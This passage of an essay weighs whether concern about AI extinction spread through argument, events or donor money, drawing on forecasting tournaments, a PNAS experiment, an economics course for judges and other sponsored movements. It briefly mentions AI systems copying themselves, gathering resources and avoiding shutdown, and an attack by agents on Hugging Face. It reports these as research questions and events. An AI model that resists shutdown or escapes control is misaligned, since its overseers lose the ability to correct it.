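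These results are the evidence in this dispute that is hardest for the merit account to explain. Superforecasters come close to the ideal judges in the definition of merit, since they are competent and most gain nothing by agreeing. They heard the arguments from people who knew the case well, and still put the chance of extinction this century below one in 200. This rules out any version of the merit account in which every able person who hears the case accepts it.

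A weaker version of the claim is still defensible. The sceptics' arguments also failed to convince the concerned, so the experiments show that informed people are hard to persuade, however good the case is. The smaller study chose people because they disagreed, which left out the undecided readers whom an idea would normally persuade first. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and neither they nor anyone else has a tested record on events late in this century.

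Superforecasters have also underestimated AI. During the tournament, they gave an average probability of 2.3% that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported reaching that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters may therefore have been too confident that progress would be slow. But an error about mathematics does not show that they were wrong about extinction, and the experts also thought the result unlikely. In 2026, when the institute asked about a smaller disaster, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the superforecasters' median probability was 70%, higher than the experts'.

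The institute has received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, but a donor who wanted only to promote fear of AI would not have welcomed a famous panel that thought extinction so unlikely.

Participants in the smaller study thought evidence about real systems was more likely to change their minds than a better essay. One of the questions most relevant to both sides was whether an outside evaluator would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The attack on Hugging Face did not settle that question, since the agents had not shown that they could survive indefinitely by themselves. But it was the kind of evidence that participants had said would matter, after eight weeks of argument had not changed their minds.

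If informed people usually change their minds this way, the arguments prepare them to understand later events. Knowing why an AI might resist shutdown lets a person recognise that behaviour in a test, where they might otherwise see only a software fault. That would explain why Hinton and Bengio, who had known the arguments for years, changed their views so quickly once the models improved. It would also make it very hard to divide the credit between the merit account and the events account.

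### Audiences, messengers and choice of argument

Public debates have also produced small shifts in opinion. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. The share of the audience that agreed with the proposition fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards.

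Audiences like that have usually chosen to come, and their views can be unusual. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment in the 40–60% range before the event. AI researchers had given 5% to a similar question in 2023. An organiser who measured opinion only at such events would learn little about persuading anyone else. The same caution applies to the gathering of effective altruists that moved towards extinction risk in 2013, since everyone there already wanted to compare ways of helping the world.

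The messenger and the style also seem to matter. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to read and rate well-known introductions to AI risk. The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces written by and for machine-learning researchers over philosophical ones. With only 28 readers, this is just a hint, though a plausible one. Merit as defined here depends on the argument, but these readers were also responding to signs that the author belonged to their field, as Frickel and Gross's proposition about framing predicts.

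It also suggests one way sponsorship could have helped without bribing anybody. Early writers on AI risk were mostly outsiders to machine learning. Fellowships and research grants later produced people who could publish at the field's conferences and use its terminology. Their colleagues might then have taken seriously an argument they had ignored when it appeared on a blog.

### Do warnings of extinction hide present harm?

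Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information. Their article *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), in the journal PNAS, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to search afterwards for a convenient result.

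Hoes and Gilardi showed different groups of participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. They then measured how worried each group was about catastrophe and present harm. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but did not make them less worried about present harm. Every group was more concerned about present harm than about catastrophe.

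Inattention to the headlines is unlikely to explain a result like this, because concern about catastrophe rose. The rise also shows that publicity can influence opinion, at least for a few minutes, which gives some support to the amplification account. A donor who pays for a popular video may well make viewers more anxious. The experiments don't show how long the anxiety lasts, and the polls give reason to doubt that it builds up year after year.

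The results weaken Nicolas Kayser-Bril's argument about distraction as it applies to the public, but he was writing mainly about politicians, who have limited committee time and must choose which bills to take up. A minister can remain just as worried about biased hiring software and still spend the year on a summit about extinction. Experiments that show headlines to volunteers can't rule that out. Finding out whether it happened would require records of what ministers and committees dropped from their agendas after the warnings of 2023.

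## Comparison with other sponsored ideas

Hoes and Gilardi measured what volunteers thought shortly after reading a headline. Donors usually hope for more, such as a lasting change in what officials decide. Economists have studied one such attempt, in which businesses and foundations paid for American federal judges to learn economics.

### A two-week course for judges

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to analyse what legal rules do and what they should be. It moved from the fringe of American legal thought to the mainstream in the late twentieth century. Henry Manne, a law professor, helped it spread by founding a two-week course for federal judges in 1976. He once asked eleven large companies for $10,000 each, stressing what the course could do for antitrust law, and ten of them paid within weeks. Judges stayed free at a beachside hotel and could bring their families. By 1990,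 40% of federal judges had attended.

In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) compared judges' rulings before and after the course. The whole judiciary was becoming more conservative at the time, so they compared each judge with colleagues in the same court who attended in other years. As an invented example, suppose a judge voted against regulators in 40% of cases before the course and 58% afterwards, while a colleague who had not yet attended went from 42% to 44%. The estimated effect would be 18 − 2 = 16 percentage points.

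This comparison works only if judges did not choose when to attend because their views were already changing. Manne admitted judges in the order they applied, and until the late 1980s he had more applicants than places, so when a judge attended depended partly on the queue. Courts also assign most cases at random, so trained judges are unlikely to have received different kinds of cases.

After the course, appeal judges became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies, and their written opinions used more economic language. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was smaller for drug crimes and may have been due to chance. This fits the teaching, since Milton Friedman always began his lectures with the case for legalising drugs.

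On a broader measure of conservative decisions in economic cases, the most cautious estimate was that the course raised their share by 5 percentage points. Judges had already decided 46% of such cases conservatively, so the course changed about 9% of the remaining 54%. Other researchers had found a corresponding rate of 11.6% for the effect of Fox News on Republican voting. On this estimate, two weeks of teaching had a real effect but did not change most decisions.

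In some versions of the study's analysis, judges had begun to turn against the agencies before they attended, so part of the effect may reflect judges signing up because they were already changing their minds. The effect on language faded in the long run. In an early draft, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022) also reported that the ideas spread to untrained judges who sat with trained ones, but the later version found little evidence of that.

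These judges come close to the people in the definition of merit. They were competent and had jobs for life, though trial judges who attended became more likely to win promotion under Republican presidents. Ash and colleagues think that the course worked because it taught real economics, and that these judges would have seen through obvious propaganda. But Manne chose who taught what. George Priest, a regular lecturer, recalled that the liberal economists had to keep to topics on which they were "hardly dangerous". Good arguments can therefore persuade able people partly because someone has left out the replies.

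The nearest equivalents in AI safety are student reading groups and programmes such as MATS and the Horizon fellowships. Nobody can study them in the same way, because they select their members and most applicants already care about the subject. A programme with more good applicants than places could fill some places by lottery, then compare the beliefs of winners and losers two years later. This comparison would be better evidence of how sponsorship affects beliefs than any figure for total grant spending.

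### Conservative donors who failed first

Manne's course was part of a larger effort by conservative donors to change American law. The standard history is *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, by the political scientist Steven Teles. Muehlhauser (2017) summarised the book in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how donors had built up young fields. He chose his cases partly because they resembled research on the risks of AI.

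The early donors paid for conservative law firms that were supposed to fight for free-market principles in court. They organised the firms by region, which tied each one to local businessmen, who dropped the principles whenever a government favour would help their own companies. The firms spent millions of dollars and won few important cases. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a blunt report on these failures for the Scaife Foundation. He told donors to depend less on business, compete for students at universities and accept that results would take decades. Many foundations followed his advice. They backed the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers, and a second generation of law firms that did win cases in the Supreme Court.

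Law and economics had done well from the start. Scholars at Chicago had worked on it since the 1940s, with some help from a conservative fund, and had plenty to discover. Douglas Baird, later dean of the law school there, joked that he won tenure by pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. The Olin Foundation learned of the field from Manne and became its largest funder. It and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989. Once Harvard and Yale had programmes, other law schools felt they had to keep up.

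Conservative donors thus both failed and succeeded in the same period, so their money alone cannot explain the successes. Teles gives much of the credit to decades of argument, during which legal conservatives discarded several of their own theories. Amplification is still part of his account, because the donors learned to spend better.

These lawyers had the advantage that Republican presidents wanted conservative judges and could appoint them. No party has had a similar use for AI safety researchers. Conservative lawyers also became less dependent on business, which was Horowitz's first piece of advice, while AI safety groups are about to become more dependent on fortunes made from AI companies.

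### Bioethics, cryonics and nanotechnology

Bioethics resembles AI safety more closely. From the 1960s on, new treatments such as heart transplants, and later scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, raised moral questions that American doctors were reluctant to discuss. Theologians and philosophers took them up, and the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations helped pay for the first institutes. Muehlhauser estimates that funders had spent $10–20 million by the end of the 1970s. None of the 94 medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of schools did by 1984.

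European doctors faced the same questions, but their professional bodies had never stopped making rules on ethics, and bioethicists there remained less important. Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics, concludes that the American newcomers filled a vacuum. Karnofsky found something similar in AI when he looked for the experts' answer to the safety arguments and could not find a good one. A small amount of money has a large effect when the established profession has neglected a subject. But the moral problem of heart transplants was visible because the operations were already happening, while AI safety's early funders were paying for work on machines that did not exist, whose risks had to be forecast.

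Two useful comparisons are cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them) and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom with tiny machines), which began among much the same people as AI safety. Yudkowsky and his first donors planned the Singularity Institute at a gathering of nanotechnology enthusiasts, and cryonics was popular on the Extropians list. Philanthropists kept both fields going for decades, but neither grew much. Cryonics companies had frozen only about 250 people by the time Muehlhauser wrote.

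Muehlhauser suspects that enthusiasts for both ideas hurt themselves by appealing to the public before they had done much science, and by belittling the chemists and biologists they needed as allies. He is very unsure of this, and notes that the ideas may not work. Early AI safety writers made similar mistakes, publishing on blogs and dismissing most of the field they were criticising, yet their ideas spread. The difference could be due to better arguments, or to events, since AI improved in public view and nobody has revived a frozen person.

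Large patrons are not always necessary either. The share of Americans who named pollution among the problems that most needed government attention rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. Foundations gave many environmental groups their first money, but small donors supplied most of their later funding, and the groups often opposed what big business wanted. Neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics, instead had a few rich backers. Its advocates developed their ideas for about thirty years before the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s created a demand for them. Open Philanthropy's grants before ChatGPT look more like the funding of neoliberalism. But Muehlhauser thinks neoliberalism succeeded largely because its policies enriched the businesses that paid for it, whereas AI safety's main donors before 2025 could expect no such return.

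### What funded climate sceptics wrote

A sponsor can also influence what a movement says. Farrell (2015, *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*) studied 164 organisations that disputed the scientific consensus on climate change, and 4,556 people connected to them. He collected everything the organisations had written on the subject from 1993 to 2013, a total of 40,785 texts according to the World Economic Forum (2015). He then used tax records to identify which groups had received money from the oil company ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations (Eco-Business, *Corporate clout backs climate deniers*), and used a computer to compare the themes and wording of the texts.

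Groups with corporate funding increasingly wrote that climate change is a natural cycle and that carbon dioxide is good for the planet. The NESS's *Scientific Consensus and Corporate Influence* (2015) also reports that the funded groups' messages were linked to one another, while the unfunded groups showed no such pattern. This could mean that sponsors coordinated the messages or that they chose groups already making claims they favored. A later study, *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, tried to connect donors with specific claims, but gaps in the funding records left it with only 14 observations.

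The data needed to apply Farrell's method to AI safety would be fairly easy to collect, since Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish most of their grants and the groups publish almost everything they write. Finding a comparison group would be harder. Farrell had many organisations without corporate money, but about three-quarters of AI safety's philanthropic money in 2025 came through one grant-maker, and groups with no link to it may differ in other ways too. Similar wording would also be weak evidence of a funder's influence, because people across the field read LessWrong and could have picked up the wording there.

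A better design would compare each group's writing before and after its first large grant. If a group wrote about job losses or surveillance before Coefficient funded it and about extinction afterwards, that would suggest that the funder steered it. A second test could examine groups that lost money when FTX collapsed. In a companion study, Farrell (2016) compared the sceptics' texts with the words of presidents and members of Congress. The same comparison could show whether phrases from funded AI safety groups reached Congress before or after events such as the Hugging Face attack.

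Even a clear result would mean something different for AI. Scientists had measured the warming that climate sceptics denied, so Farrell could treat the funded claims as contradicting established science. AI researchers have no comparable consensus about the risk of extinction from AI. Oil companies also had an obvious reason to fund doubt about warming, whereas Moskovitz and Tallinn have funded warnings about an industry they invested in.

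### Patrons of the civil rights movement

Climate sceptics had corporate sponsors, but most of the early civil rights protesters in the American South had none. In 1986 the sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert matched newspaper reports of Black protest with records of foundation grants. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, they found that people mobilised before the outside money arrived and that foundations were reacting to an existing movement.

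Jenkins and Eckert also found that the money favoured moderate, professionally run organisations over the groups that led sit-ins and marches, a pattern they called channelling. The patrons could choose which of several sincere groups would be able to hire staff, so they did not have to change anyone's mind. The slides also cover evidence that militancy by radicals increased the funding of moderates, presumably because donors frightened of the radicals wanted somebody else to talk to.

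Something similar may be happening in AI safety. Coefficient funds technical research and policy fellowships, but not Holly Elmore's PauseAI US. Yudkowsky and Soares, who also want a halt to AI development, may have made the funded think tanks look reasonable by comparison. But in AI safety the donations came before the protests. The Singularity Institute had donors from the day it opened, and for two decades there were no mass protests for funders to channel. Black Americans were also protesting against harm they suffered every day, so nobody had to persuade them that the problem existed.

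### The same donors' other causes

Peter Thiel's other causes suggest that his money was not enough to make an idea popular. In 2006, the year he first gave $100,000 to Yudkowsky's institute, he pledged $3.5 million for research on slowing ageing. Two years later he gave $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute, which hoped to build floating cities with their own laws, but nobody has built one. Research on ageing has since attracted far more money, mostly from other rich people, but politicians rarely discuss it.

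Moskovitz and Tuna have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on farm animal welfare. Gallup found that 5% of Americans called themselves vegetarian in 2012 and 4% in 2023. Judging the spending by these figures is a little unfair, because much of the money paid for campaigns to make food companies stop buying eggs from caged hens. Many companies agreed, so the donors did change business practices, but they had no visible effect on people's beliefs about eating meat.

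Open Philanthropy also funded work on preventing pandemics for several years before COVID-19. That cause shared many supporters with AI safety, and the pandemic killed more than a million Americans. In 2021 the Biden White House proposed a $65 billion plan to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress funded little of it. This counts somewhat against both the events account and the amplification account. AI safety may have fared differently because most people wanted to forget the pandemic once it ended, while AI kept improving.

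Tallinn is less useful here because most of his giving goes to AI.

These failures show that the donors' support was not enough to spread an idea, but not that AI safety had better arguments than the causes that failed. Suppose a donor backs ten unusual ideas and each has an independent 10% chance of becoming famous, whatever its quality. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. People would then look for the reason that idea succeeded, even though it succeeded by chance.

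### Rival ideas about AI

AI safety also had rivals with rich backers, including AI ethics, which technology companies sponsored in the late 2010s. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft set up the Partnership on AI in 2016 to promote good practice, and in 2019 Facebook gave $7.5 million for an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. Google announced an outside ethics council in March 2019 and scrapped it about a week later, after employees objected to one of the members. In 2020 Timnit Gebru left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. She says the company fired her, and she became better known after leaving, as a critic of Google.

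Ideas about bias and discrimination did spread, and ordinary people worry more about present harms than about extinction. The companies probably deserve little credit for that, since some of the most influential work criticised their products. Independent foundations also had money for the subject. In November 2023 ten of them, including Ford and MacArthur, promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, over four times Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants that year by the LessWrong count. These totals cover different periods and purposes, but they do not suggest that extinction got attention because work on present harms lacked funders.

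Accelerationism, the view that faster technological progress is good and that restraining it does harm, has even richer patrons. The label "effective accelerationism" spread on Twitter in 2022. Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. He and his allies, who also funded super PACs, have had considerable success with the Trump administration. However, large majorities for safety rules in 2026 polls suggest that they have not persuaded the public.

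Accelerationists have had only a few years to spread their ideas, and their task is harder because many Americans were already worried about intelligent machines in 2015. A campaign needs less money to reinforce an existing fear than to remove it. AI safety therefore had an advantage that came from neither its donors nor the quality of its arguments.

### Creating, speeding and steering belief

Money comes closest to creating belief when listeners have no settled view, hear mainly one side and trust the person teaching them. Manne's judges were in roughly that position. So are some congressional aides who learn about AI from a sponsored fellow, and perhaps the viewers of a sponsored video. That description does not fit Hinton and Bengio, who knew the subject better than anyone the donors could have sent to teach them, or the people who were worried about intelligent machines in 2015.

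A donor can more easily speed up an idea that already has capable supporters who cannot make a living from it. The John A. Hartford Foundation did this for geriatrics, the medical care of old people, with $451 million in grants by 2012. Geriatrics already had journals and textbooks, but too few specialists for an ageing population. AI safety between 2016 and 2022 fits this description well. Any estimate of how many years donations saved AI safety is a guess, because the field might have found other funders after ChatGPT, though those funders would have had fewer trained people to hire.

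Steering is harder to detect because a movement can have the same size and basic belief whichever members donors fund. In AI safety, it would appear in what people propose to do about the danger, such as evaluating models or halting their development. The most useful records would be the applications donors rejected, which would show what unfunded believers wanted to do, but grant databases list only accepted applications.
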